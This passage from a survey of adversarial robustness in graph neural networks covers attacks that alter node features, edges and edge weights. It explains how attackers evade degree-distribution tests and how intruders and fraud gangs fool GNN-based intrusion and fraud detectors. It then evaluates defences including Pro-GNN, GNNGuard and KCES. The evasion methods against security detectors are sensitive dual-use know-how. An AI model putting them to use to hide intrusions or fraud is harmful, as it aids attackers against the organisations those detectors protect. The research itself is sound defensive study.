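A real attacker may also control only a few ordinary accounts. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) studied an attacker who sees no predictions, can alter only 1% of the nodes, and cannot alter the 10% or 30% with the most links. The attacker changes node features, not edges, so the results are about attackers with limited access rather than about edge flips.

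An attacker can choose which nodes to alter by simulating random walks on the graph. At each step, a walker moves to one of the node's neighbours or stays put, all with equal probability. Let M be the matrix of these one-step probabilities. The importance of node i is the sum of column i of M^L, which adds up the chances of reaching i in L steps from every starting node. Under the assumptions of Ma and colleagues, this sum is proportional to the expected increase in the model's loss when the attacker alters node i. With L = 1, a node with three neighbours that have no other links scores 3 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. If each neighbour had two more links, the score would be only 4 × 1/4 = 1. A node with few links can therefore have a lot of influence if its neighbours have few other links.

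Choosing the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss but soon stopped causing new errors, because the chosen nodes often affected the same targets. Ma and colleagues corrected this by skipping the neighbours of each chosen node and no longer counting targets it would probably affect. With the top 10% of nodes excluded on Cora, the corrected method lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for random nodes. On a seven-layer version of JK-Net, a GNN that combines the outputs of its layers, it lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 52.7%, compared with 68.8% for random nodes.

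These results show that an attacker can identify which accounts are worth controlling from the graph alone. They are weaker evidence that an attack can work without any knowledge of the model, because Ma and colleagues chose which features to change using the victim model's gradients, averaged over all nodes. The gradients were meant as a stand-in for an attacker's domain knowledge.

### When do flips transfer to another model?

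Edge flips chosen on a surrogate can work on a victim because both models depend on the same graph. Chang and colleagues offer an explanation based on their filter, in which changing an edge changes the eigenvalues of P and therefore the filter of every model built on P. This helps explain why the outputs of different models change together, but not why both models mislabel a particular node.

Attacks transfer less reliably when the victim combines neighbours differently from the surrogate. In a toy example, a node and its two neighbours all have the value +1. If the surrogate averages all the values equally, adding four false neighbours of −1 brings the mean to (3 − 4)/7 = −0.14 and flips the label. If the victim instead gives half the weight to the node's own value and half to the mean of its neighbours, the same four insertions leave the result at 0.5 − 0.17 = 0.33, and no number of −1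 neighbours could make it negative. This may partly explain why GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate, resisted SGA's edge flips better than GCN did.

Edge flips chosen on the surrogate can also fail on the victim because the two models have different boundaries between classes. Lan and Yuan give this as a reason to query the victim directly. In the earlier toy example with a target of +0.2, three insertions brought the mean to −0.13, which crosses a surrogate boundary at 0 but not a victim boundary at −0.2. A fourth insertion would bring the mean to −0.26 and flip the label in both models, so an attacker with budget left can make transfer more likely by pushing well past the surrogate's boundary.

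The success of a poisoning attack also depends on the training set. Metattack's edge flips lost most of their effect when Zhan and Pei trained the same type of GCN on a different set of labelled nodes. An attacker whose surrogate has the right architecture can therefore still do little damage if he is wrong about which labels the victim will learn from.

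## Which edge changes would pass unnoticed, and could a real attacker make them?

Most of the attacks described so far limit how many edges the attacker may change, on the assumption that a few changes will pass unnoticed and won't alter the correct labels. A person can check this for an image by comparing the altered version with the original. Nobody can inspect 5,000 citation links like that, so researchers have proposed numerical tests of whether an altered graph still looks normal. These tests do not show whether a node's original label is still correct.

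### Nettack's test of the degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues argued that a budget alone might not keep an attack hidden, especially if the budget is large. Nettack therefore also checks the degree distribution. In many real networks, the share of nodes with d links falls roughly as a power law, d^(−α), so most nodes have few links and a few have very many. The test compares how well the degrees in the original and altered graphs fit one shared power law versus a separate one for each graph.

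1. For each graph, list the degrees of all n nodes with at least d_min links, and estimate α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log( dᵢ / (d_min − ½) ).
2. Join the two lists and estimate a third α from the combined list.
3. For each of the three lists, calculate the log-likelihood l, which measures how well its own power law fits it.
4. Calculate Λ = 2 · [ l(original) + l(altered) ] − 2 · l(combined), and allow the edge flip only if Λ is below 0.004.

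If the two lists were independent samples from the same power law, Λ would exceed 0.004 about 95% of the time. A conventional test at the 5% level would flag a graph only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues chose the much stricter threshold of 0.004 because they assumed an inspector would rather investigate many clean graphs than miss an altered one.

The threshold of 0.004 is strict. For small changes and an exact fit, Λ is about nε²/2, where n is the number of nodes counted and ε is the relative change in the average of log(d/d_min). If all 2,810 nodes of Cora-ML count, this threshold allows the average to shift by about 0.17%, while a threshold of 3.84 would allow about 5.2%.

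Limiting changes to the degree distribution hardly weakened Nettack. On Cora-ML, the constrained attack still made its surrogate model misclassify the targets, and without the constraint the degree distribution drifted steadily away from the original.

### How attackers get past such tests

The test uses only the number of links each node has, not where they lead. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) described a simple way to exploit this in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. Suppose linked papers i and j share one topic, and linked papers u and v share another. An attacker replaces these two links with i–v and u–j. All four papers keep their degrees, so Λ is exactly zero, but two links within topics have become two links between topics. By repeating the swap, the attacker can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one.

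A similar swap evades a test of degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. The attacker only has to choose i and u with equal degrees, and j and v with equal degrees. Gosch and colleagues also point out that some real graphs do not follow a power law.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, 2025) measured how much an attacker gives up by avoiding detection. They examined four tests: Nettack's likelihood ratio, and three that measure the largest gap between the original and attacked graphs' cumulative distributions of degree, clustering coefficient or node homophily. They ran PGD on Cora with four times the intended budget to get a pool of harmful edges. From this pool, they added edges one at a time, choosing those that raised a test's score least, until they reached the intended budget.

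The scores fell by 64% to 100% compared with an ordinary PGD attack of the same size. The attack's effect on accuracy shrank by at most two percentage points, and for two of the tests it grew slightly. An attacker evidently has many harmful edges to choose from and can pick the inconspicuous ones.

These careful attacks also had to be large before a test detected them. Scores stayed near zero until the attacker had added edges equal to about 5% to 12% of the original number, and no test reached significance at the 5% level when the attacker had added less than 10%. The 10% figure does not apply to Nettack's own threshold, which is far stricter. The tests may miss smaller attacks partly because they treat the original and altered graphs as separate samples. An altered graph that keeps nearly all its original edges will usually differ from the original much less than a second random sample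 would.

Jo and colleagues proposed a measure called HidenSeek, which uses a GNN trained to recognise attack edges. The measure is the probability that the GNN scores a random original edge as more genuine than a random attack edge. It is 0.5 if the GNN cannot tell them apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Because the measure compares pairs of edges, a small attack still registers when there are thousands of genuine edges. The GNN detected attack edges better than eleven other methods in 23 of 28 comparisons, although a future attacker could also try to evade a trained detector.

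### When do new edges change the correct label?

An attack could pass every such test and still change the correct label. If most of a node's neighbours now belong to another class, that class may be the better label. Gosch and colleagues argue that researchers have often counted such cases as successful attacks when the model changed its prediction, and as robustness when it kept the old label.

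To separate the cases, they compare the model with a reference classifier whose predictions are treated as the truth. The two must agree on the clean graph. If the attack changes the model's prediction but not the reference's, the altered graph is a genuine adversarial example. If it changes only the reference's prediction, the model is over-robust. A model that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust whenever the reference's prediction changes.

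Nobody has a perfect reference classifier for real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with two equally likely classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives about the same numbers of links per node as in Cora. Each node has 21 random features whose averages differ between the classes. K is the distance between these averages in standard deviations, so a higher K makes the features more informative.

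Since the probabilities are known, one can calculate the most likely class of any node exactly. Each link to a node of a given class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Suppose a node has three neighbours in class A and one in class B. Its links favour class A by 4.2², or about 18 to 1. Two more links to class B make the odds even, and a third makes class B more likely by 4.2 to 1. Unless the node's features favour class A strongly enough to outweigh this, the three insertions have changed the correct answer from A to B.

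For each K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs, added 1,000 test nodes to each graph one at a time, and linked each test node to nodes of the other class. The table shows how often this changed the most likely class. The first row shows the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the features.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 99.3% |
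| Label changed, 1 edge | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Label changed, 3 edges | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| Label changed, edges = degree | 60.0% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 3.2% |
| Label changed, edges = degree + 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 9.1% |

The last row uses the budget from the Nettack experiments. When the edges matter for classification, that budget is enough to change the correct label of nearly every node.

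Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness by counting how many edge changes a model withstood at each node, relative to the node's degree. They then counted again, stopping where the correct label changed. At K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's degree, 30.3% of a GCN's apparent robustness lay beyond that point under a weak attack that linked the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, the figure was 11.4%.

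Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, lowered the 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy. Although these percentages are large, Gosch and colleagues found that excluding over-robustness did not change how the models ranked under strong attacks, though it could change the ranking under weak ones.

They could not measure over-robustness directly on Cora-ML, but they found signs of it. When they linked papers to similar papers on one other topic, more than half of those that started with a single link kept their predicted topic after ten such additions. Yet Nettack makes a GCN mislabel almost every low-degree target with a handful of changes. A GCN can therefore keep its prediction after many ordinary-looking links are added but change it after a few links chosen to mislead it.

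How widely this objection applies depends on what a label means. The reference classifier calculates the most likely class as if every edge had arisen naturally. That suits a social media account that a criminal takes over, because the new connections are real evidence that the account has changed. But inserting false citations into a database does not change the topic of a paper on neural networks, so a model that keeps the paper's old label is correct.

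### Changing the weight of an edge

An attacker might also keep every edge and change only the edge weights. *SEA* (Wang, 2025) proposes such a method, the spectral edge attack, which needs the internal representations that a trained GNN computes for the nodes. The attacker builds a second graph by linking each node to the 50 nodes with the most similar representations, then compares it with the original.

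The comparison uses the Laplacian of each graph, the diagonal matrix of its degrees minus its adjacency matrix. Call the Laplacians L_X for the original graph and L_Y for the second one. For a pattern x that gives each node a number, xᵀLx adds up the squared differences across all edges. The attacker looks for patterns that make xᵀL_X x large relative to xᵀL_Y x, meaning that they change sharply across original links but little between nodes the model represents similarly. These patterns are the leading eigenvectors vᵢ of L_Y⁺L_X, where L_Y⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L_Y and ζᵢ are the eigenvalues. Each original edge between p and q then gets the score

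score(p, q) = Σ ζᵢ · ( vᵢ(p) − vᵢ(q) )², summed over the 20 largest eigenvalues.

A high score roughly means that two linked nodes are far apart in the model's representations. In a homophilous graph, many of these links probably join nodes of different classes, so strengthening them would add to the misleading evidence a GNN already receives.

Wang tested the attack on Cora by raising the weights of the top 10% of edges from 1 to 2. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the attack, with the average of ten trials on random edges for comparison. GAT is a GNN that learns how much attention to give each neighbour.

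| Model | No attack | After random reweighting | After SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 89.54% | 89.79% | 88.31% |
| GAT | 88.44% | 88.40% | 87.40% |
| GraphSAGE | 89.17% | 88.94% | 88.55% |

Edges chosen by the score do more damage than randomly chosen ones, but the damage is small, at most 1.23 percentage points. Xu and colleagues did about eight times as much damage to a GCN on Cora by using PGD to flip 5% of the edges, although their training set-up was different.

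Wang presents reweighting as harder to detect than adding or deleting edges, but did not test this. In Cora, every edge starts with a weight of 1, so about 540 edges with a weight of 2 would be easy to find. The attack would be easier to hide in a graph where weights already vary, such as one whose weights count the payments between each pair of accounts.

### What can an intruder on a computer network change?

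Most benchmark attacks let the attacker flip the edge between any two nodes, which few real attackers could do. *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) works out what an intruder who controls at least one machine in a company's network can do. The company's detector builds a graph from netflows, short records of who communicated with whom, for how long and how much data they exchanged. Endpoints are nodes, and communications are edges.

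The intruder can add an edge by sending traffic to another machine, and a single packet is enough to create a netflow. He can add a node by contacting an address or port that is not yet in the graph. To delete an edge, he would have to break into the system that records the traffic, which is usually among the best protected in the network. He could try to add edges between machines he does not control by faking the sender's address, but common security measures prevent this. He is therefore limited to insertions, which also do more harm than deletions on the benchmark graphs.

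In such a graph, the detector classifies edges instead of nodes. Some detectors first convert the graph into a line graph, in which each communication becomes a node and two nodes are linked if their communications share an endpoint. Detection is then node classification, and each extra communication, which inserts an edge in the original graph, injects a new node with its own links into the line graph.

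*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) tests three attacks of this type on E-GraphSAGE, a GNN that classifies communications. The intruder opens harmless connections from compromised endpoints to random targets, sends malicious traffic to random targets, or contacts new endpoints. The intruder knows that a GNN probably monitors the network, but cannot see its training data or predictions. The recorded traffic covers five botnets from the CTU-13 dataset and eight other threats from TON-IoT, with ten harmless communications for every malicious one. Galli and colleagues trained a separate detector for each threat.

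Opening harmless connections was usually the most damaging attack. The detector for the Menti botnet found all the malicious communications on clean data, but only 2.7% under this attack, averaged over tests with one to 20 added connections per compromised endpoint. Sending more malicious traffic sometimes made the intruder easier to catch, because it created a recognisable pattern. Contacting new endpoints had an effect only when the attacker added more than 100 of them.

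Venturi and colleagues also reported that one new connection from each compromised endpoint was often enough to ruin detection. They treated every combination of address and port as an endpoint, so one machine can account for many. In their test graph for Menti, 201 compromised endpoints made one new connection each, which added 2.3% to the 8,558 existing edges. With 20 connections each, the attack would add 47%.

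Galli and colleagues then hardened the detectors by adding harmless communications between rarely used endpoints to the training data, a form of adversarial training. The Menti detector's average detection rate under attack rose from 2.7% to 92.6%, the largest improvement in the study. On clean traffic, the average F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, hardly changed, going from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on TON-IoT.

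No hardened detector caught everything, even though the test favoured the detectors. The most damaging attack added harmless connections much like those in the new training data, and the intruder picked targets at random without adapting to the defence.

### What can a group of fraudsters change?

Fraudsters can open accounts, post reviews or file claims, but they usually cannot edit records that belong to other people. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) therefore simulates gangs that add new nodes and links to hide their existing fraudulent nodes. It uses three graphs built from real data: news articles, linked if the same users shared them; Yelp reviews; and claims from an anonymous insurance company.

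The MonTi attack generates the features and links of all the new nodes at once. The attacker cannot see the detector, so he designs the attack on a surrogate GCN. The detector's weights stay fixed. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that three GNN fraud detectors classified as harmless, before and after the attack.

| Detector | News | Yelp reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
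| CARE-GNN | 48.0% → 88.4% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% → 89.4% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
| GAGA | 21.7% → 41.3% | 28.0% → 29.6% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The results vary widely with the data and the detector. The attack was very effective against two detectors on news articles, but those detectors already missed about half of the fraudulent nodes without an attack. On insurance claims, the same two detectors missed only slightly more fraudulent nodes under attack than without one.

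Careful placement of the links explains only part of the effect. When Choi and colleagues gave the new nodes random links in the news graph, CARE-GNN still missed 79.6% of the fraudulent nodes, compared with 88.8% for the full method in the same test. Larger gangs were also harder to catch. CARE-GNN missed 98.7% when the gang and its immediate surroundings contained more than 1,000 nodes, compared with 58.7% when they contained ten or fewer. The budget gave larger gangs more new nodes, which may explain part of this difference.

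The simulated gangs also knew more than most fraudsters would, because they could see the whole graph and some of its labels. The fraud experiments by Choi and colleagues added artificial nodes to existing datasets, and the intrusion experiments by Galli and colleagues altered recorded traffic, so neither set documents an attack on a deployed system.

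## How do defences try to remove or resist changed edges?

A defender receives the altered graph without knowing which edges are false, so every defence relies on an assumption about how false edges differ from real ones. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* groups 49 published defences by whether they improve the graph, the model's architecture or its training. The original papers mostly tested them against attacks that ignored the defence, and attacks designed for a particular defence have since done far more damage.

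### Dropping edges between dissimilar nodes

Jaccard-GCN grew out of an experiment in which Wu and colleagues let training adjust the edge weights of an attacked graph. Training gave low weights to most of the links between papers with no words in common. Deleting such links before training seemed likely to help about as much, without extra weights to learn. Jaccard-GCN therefore calculates the Jaccard similarity between the features of the two nodes on each edge, deletes the edges that score below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest.

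In their tests, Wu and colleagues deleted only edges between nodes whose features had a Jaccard similarity of zero. After Nettack attacked 40 target nodes in Cora-ML, an undefended GCN classified 2.5% of them correctly, while a GCN with this filter (Jaccard-GCN) classified 60% correctly. On Citeseer, the filter raised the figure from 2.5% to 77.5%. It changed accuracy on the clean graphs by at most 0.2 percentage points and added less than eight seconds to training.

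A filter that deletes edges between nodes with low Jaccard similarity assumes that false edges join nodes with dissimilar features and that real edges rarely do. False edges can easily pass a threshold of zero, since two papers with 20 words each that share a single word have a similarity of 1/39, or 0.026. A higher threshold stops more false edges but also deletes more real ones. The filter cannot restore edges that the attacker deleted, and it does not work on graphs without node features, such as Polblogs.

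Both parts of the assumption can fail on heterophilous graphs. If real edges mostly join unlike nodes, the filter may delete much of the useful structure. It would also keep a harmful edge that joins two similar nodes, which can happen between high-degree nodes in a strongly heterophilous graph.

### Keeping a low-rank approximation

SVD-GCN looks for false edges in the structure of the graph instead of the features. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation before training. The defender splits A into patterns, each weighted by a singular value σᵢ, and keeps only the r largest:

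A ≈ σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

In the earlier example, there are two groups of five nodes, with every pair inside a group linked. If an attacker adds one edge between the groups and the defender keeps only the two largest singular values, the false edge has a weight of 0.31, while the real edges have weights of about 0.8. If the attacker instead deletes an edge inside a group, the approximation restores it with a weight of 0.57, which a filter that only deletes edges could not do.

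The approximation also creates links that were never in the graph. After the insertion, each end of the false edge has links with a weight of about 0.14 to the other four nodes in the opposite group. On a large graph, these links turn a sparse matrix into a dense one, which creates the same memory problem that limits PGD. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) names computation over dense matrices as a common obstacle to defences that are both robust and efficient.

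SVD-GCN replaces the graph's adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation that keeps only the largest singular values. It assumes that these contain the class information and that the attack affects the small ones. The SVD-GCN paper reports that Metattack, like Nettack, mainly alters the small values. However, an attacker with a large budget can add many links between the same two communities, which together produce a large singular value that the approximation keeps.

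### Learning the graph and the weights together

Both of these defences clean the graph once, before training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, proposed Pro-GNN, which keeps revising the graph while it trains the classifier. It learns a new adjacency matrix S, with entries between 0 and 1, together with the GNN's weights θ, by minimising

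‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖∗ + γ·ℓ(θ, S) + λ·tr(XᵀL̂X).

A is the attacked adjacency matrix, and α, β, γ and λ set the importance of the terms:

- ‖A − S‖² is the sum of squared differences between the two matrices. It keeps S close to the graph that the defender received.
- ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of S, which favours a graph with few edges.
- ‖S‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of S, which favours a low-rank graph.
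- ℓ(θ, S) is the GNN's training loss on the labelled nodes.
- tr(XᵀL̂X) measures how much features differ across edges, where L̂ is the normalised Laplacian of S. It equals ½ Σ Sᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖², with x for a node's features and d for its degree, so a strong edge between unlike nodes is costly.

Training starts with S = A and random weights, and repeats these steps with a step size of η:

1. Move S a little in the direction that lowers the first, fourth and fifth terms.
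2. Subtract ηβ from every singular value of S, and set any negative result to zero.
3. Shrink every entry of S towards zero by ηα.
4. Make S symmetric and cut off its entries at 0 and 1.
5. Hold S fixed and train θ for several steps.

The second step shrinks every singular value, whereas SVD-GCN keeps or discards each one. In the example with one false edge between two groups, the singular values include 4.24, 3.83, 1.83 and 0.24. Subtracting 0.5 from each and setting negative results to 0 leaves 3.74, 3.33, 1.33 and 0.

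In the original experiments, Jin and colleagues trained each model on graphs that Metattack had poisoned. The table shows accuracy on Cora by the share of edges changed. RGCN is a defence that represents nodes as probability distributions.

| Model | Clean | 5% changed | 25% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5% | 76.6% | 47.5% |
| RGCN | 83.1% | 77.4% | 50.5% |
| SVD-GCN | 80.6% | 78.4% | 52.1% |
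| Jaccard-GCN | 82.1% | 79.1% | 60.8% |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0% | 82.3% | 69.7% |

Jin and colleagues also trained a network that ignored the edges completely, and it scored 62.1%. At the 25% budget, RGCN, SVD-GCN and Jaccard-GCN all scored lower than this, so only Pro-GNN gained accuracy from using the edges.

The feature term contributed much of this, as Pro-GNN's accuracy at the 25% budget fell to 56.5% without it. On Polblogs, which has no features to compare, the version without that term still scored 93.3% with 5% of the edges changed, compared with 73.1% for a GCN and 89.1% for SVD-GCN. Polblogs has two classes and dense connections, which probably suits a low-rank defence. Learning the graph first and training the GNN afterwards worked well on Cora under heavy attack but not under light attack, so training the two together also mattered.

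Pro-GNN assumes that the clean graph is sparse, low-rank and smooth in its features, and that the attack disturbs these properties. On a heterophilous graph, the feature term would penalise real edges, much as the Jaccard filter would delete them. Pro-GNN is also slow because it repeatedly computes the singular value decomposition of an n × n matrix during training.

### Weighting neighbours by similarity

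GNNGuard changes how the model combines neighbours. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, designed it as an addition to existing GNNs. At each layer, it calculates the cosine similarity s(u, v) of the representations of each node u and neighbour v, and gives the neighbour the weight

α(u, v) = [ s(u, v) / Σ s(u, w) ] · N/(N + 1),

where the sum runs over all neighbours w of u, and N is the number of neighbours with non-zero similarity. The node's own representation gets a weight of 1/(N + 1).

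For example, suppose a node with value 0.2 has two real neighbours, each with value +1 and similarity 0.3, and a false neighbour with value −1 and similarity 0.05. The real neighbours each get a weight of 0.35, the false one gets 0.06 and the node itself gets 0.25. The weighted average is 0.68, compared with 0.30 for a plain mean.

GNNGuard then prunes suspicious edges. A small learned function turns the edge's two weights, one in each direction, into a score, and GNNGuard drops the edge if the score is below a threshold. To prevent sudden changes between layers, the final weight ω combines the new weight with the one from the layer before:

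ωₖ = b · ωₖ₋₁ + (1 − b) · α̂ₖ,

where α̂ₖ is the weight at layer k after pruning and b is a learned number between 0 and 1.

In one test, Nettack added four false citations to a paper on internet technology, linking it to dissimilar papers on artificial intelligence. The GNN then misclassified the paper as artificial intelligence. When trained with GNNGuard on the same altered graph, the GNN gave the right label with a confidence of 0.489, close to the 0.536 on the clean graph.

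Zhang and Zitnik attacked 40 targets per graph with a budget equal to each target's degree. On Cora, an undefended GCN classified 25.0% of them correctly, SVD-GCN 47.5%, Jaccard-GCN 52.5% and a GCN with GNNGuard 70.5%. On ogbn-arxiv, GNNGuard raised accuracy only from 23.5% to 42.5%. Pruning contributed more to that gain than the memory between layers did, as accuracy fell to 35.0% without pruning but only to 40.5% without memory.

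Against Metattack on Cora, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy from 53.1% to 72.9% when the attacker changed 25% of the edges, but only from 77.1% to 77.6% when the attacker changed 5%.

Like Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard relies on homophily, treating similarity between nodes as a sign that an edge is real. Zhang and Zitnik also reported success on heterophilous graphs, but there they compared nodes by their counts of 73 graphlet positions, the same orbits that GOttack uses, instead of by their features. They built synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes by attaching house-shaped patterns to cycles, and labelled each node by its position in the pattern. On these graphs, GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy under Nettack from 38.5% to 71.5%.

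This test favoured the defence, because the orbit counts describe the same structural positions that define the labels. It shows that GNNGuard can work even when linked nodes lack similar features, if the defender knows a better measure of similarity. Finding such a measure for a real heterophilous graph may be the main difficulty.

### Representing nodes as distributions

*Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced RGCN, which represents each node by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a variance for each hidden feature, instead of a fixed vector. Attackers tend to link nodes from different communities, and the variances are meant to absorb these unexpected changes. RGCN gives less weight to features with high variance when it combines neighbours, and samples from the final distribution to calculate the training loss.

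A simplified version shows how the weighting could help. Suppose each value is weighted by e^(−variance), and a node with value 0.2 has two neighbours with value +1, all three with a variance of 0.1. Adding a false neighbour with value −1 and a variance of 2 would make the weighted average 0.65. If the false neighbour's variance were also 0.1, the average would be 0.30, the same as without the defence.

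RGCN therefore assumes that harmful neighbours have unusually high variances. But a false neighbour can be a typical member of its own community, uncertain only in its link to the target. In the Nettack test on Cora, RGCN classified 21.5% of targets correctly, slightly fewer than the undefended GCN. Zhang and Zitnik suggest that the Gaussian layer cannot absorb such a large change when all the false edges are close to one node.

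### Replacing the mean with a median

Another approach is to limit how far any single neighbour can move the result, without deciding which neighbour is false. Suppose a node has value 0.2 and two neighbours of value +1, and its label is the sign of the average over all three. If an attacker adds a neighbour of value −5, the mean drops from 0.73 to −0.7 and the label flips. The median is 0.6 after the attack, so a defence that uses it keeps the label positive. If the false neighbour's value were −500, the mean would be about −124, but the median would still be 0.6.

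An exact median is awkward to train with because it depends only on the middle values. Soft-Median, which Geisler and colleagues published alongside their large-scale attacks, uses a smooth approximation. One such approximation is an average that weights each value by e^(−distance from the median). In the example, the value −5 is 5.6 away from the median and gets a weight of 0.004, while the other three values get 0.67 each. The weighted average is 0.72, almost the same as the mean before the attack.

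This defence relies on false neighbours being a minority and having extreme values. If the attacker instead inserts ordinary neighbours with a value of −1 in the example, the median and the mean both turn negative after three insertions. Low-degree nodes can therefore still be attacked with few insertions.

Even when the predicted label stays correct, false neighbours bias the median. In the example, the median is 1 without the false neighbour, 0.6 with one value of −5, and 0.2 with two. This happens because the median minimises the sum of absolute distances to all the values, so a distant value pulls on it as strongly as a near one. RUNG, a later robust aggregator, reduces this bias with a penalty that levels off at a set distance, so neighbours beyond that distance have no pull.

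In the one-number example, a RUNG-style penalty that levels off at a distance of 3 keeps the result at 1 after one or two false neighbours of −5 are added. A neighbour of −1 is only 2 away from that result, so it still influences it somewhat. RUNG therefore depends even more than the median does on false neighbours being far from the real ones.

### Training on random variations

GRAND leaves the edges alone and tries to make the classifier less dependent on any one of them. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, it makes several copies of the data, sets random features to zero in each, and spreads the remaining features over one step, two steps and more:

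X̄ = AX + A²X + ….

The same fully connected network then classifies the nodes in every copy, and an extra loss penalises predictions that differ between copies.

Suppose a node of value 0.2 has two real neighbours of +1 and a false one of −1. If one copy sets the false neighbour to zero, the mean of all four values is 0.55. If another copy sets a real neighbour to zero, the mean is 0.05. The extra loss pushes the network to make the same prediction from both copies, so it learns to rely less on any single neighbour.

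GRAND does not need false edges to look different from real ones. It assumes that most of the information from nearby nodes is reliable, so random subsets of it should lead to the same predicted class. This assumption fails when a node has more false neighbours than real ones. The subsets may then agree on the wrong class, and GRAND's consistency loss would reinforce the error.

### KCES, a recent edge filter

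Newer defences still use the idea of deleting suspicious edges before training. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, replace similarity between neighbours with a score for how much each edge changes the difficulty of the whole classification task. The method needs neither true labels nor a trained GNN:

1. Average the features over each node's neighbourhood and group the nodes into as many clusters as there are classes. The clusters serve as provisional labels y.
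2. Build a matrix H that records how similar every pair of nodes is after the averaging.
3. Calculate the graph's kernel complexity, GKC = 2yᵀH⁻¹y / n, where n is the number of nodes.
4. Remove one edge, recalculate GKC and record the absolute change as that edge's score. Repeat this for every edge.
5. Delete a chosen share of the edges, starting with the highest scores.

GKC is high when similar nodes have different labels. For two nodes whose averaged features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, GKC is 2.3 if both labels are +1, but 17.5 if one is +1 and the other is −1. An attacker who links nodes from different classes makes their averaged features more alike, which tends to raise GKC.

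However, the score measures only the size of the change, so an edge whose removal makes the task much harder scores as high as one whose removal makes it much easier. Jia and colleagues prove that the test error after removing an edge is at most √GKC + √score plus a term that shrinks as the graph grows. This upper bound rises with the score, so the proof does not show that deleting high-scoring edges lowers the error.

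The case for deleting high-scoring edges is experimental. On attacked versions of Cora and PubMed, deleting them gave better accuracy than deleting random edges, and deleting low-scoring edges gave the worst accuracy. Jia and colleagues then tested KCES on five graphs against Metattack, MinMax (an attack from Xu and colleagues), DICE, Nettack and random changes. All but Nettack had a budget of 25% of the edges. The table shows each model's accuracy after training on the attacked graph.

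| Defence | Cora, Nettack | Cora, Metattack | PubMed, Nettack | PubMed, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 57.8% | 53.1% | 66.7% | 46.1% |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7% | 63.4% | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| SVD-GCN | 74.7% | 61.9% | 80.1% | 82.8% |
| GNNGuard | 62.7% | 70.8% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 76.7% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| KCES | 82.2% | 83.0% | 86.2% | 86.5% |

Under Metattack, KCES came within about one point of its accuracy on clean Cora (84.0%) and slightly exceeded its accuracy on clean PubMed (86.2%). On PubMed, the defended model may have relied mostly on features, since Jia and colleagues deleted 75% of the attacked graph's edges in their analysis of edge scores. PubMed's features are informative enough that the network without edges scored 84.1% in tests by Jin and colleagues.

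The older defences also rank differently in the two studies. With 25% of Cora's edges changed by Metattack, Pro-GNN beat Jaccard-GCN by 8.9 points in its own paper but lost to it by 11.9 points in the KCES paper. Both studies used the same version of Cora and trained on about 10% of the nodes. Differences in tuning or in the attack itself may explain the reversal, and could also affect KCES's lead over the others.

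Jia and colleagues describe KCES as efficient because it needs no training. However, the algorithm as written builds and inverts an n × n matrix for every edge, or more than 5,000 times for Cora. They also did not test KCES against an attack designed to avoid high scores. An attacker would not need access to the model to do this, because anyone with the graph and its features can calculate the scores.

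## What happens when the attacker targets the defence itself?

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to look for harmful edges that fit its assumptions. For example, if the attacker links the target only to papers that share at least one word with it, Jaccard-GCN with a threshold of zero will keep every false edge.

Researchers working on image classifiers adopted such attacks before graph researchers did. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images, and a year later Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* explains that those seven relied on disrupting the gradients an attacker follows. Changes that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker could find them by working around the disrupted gradients.

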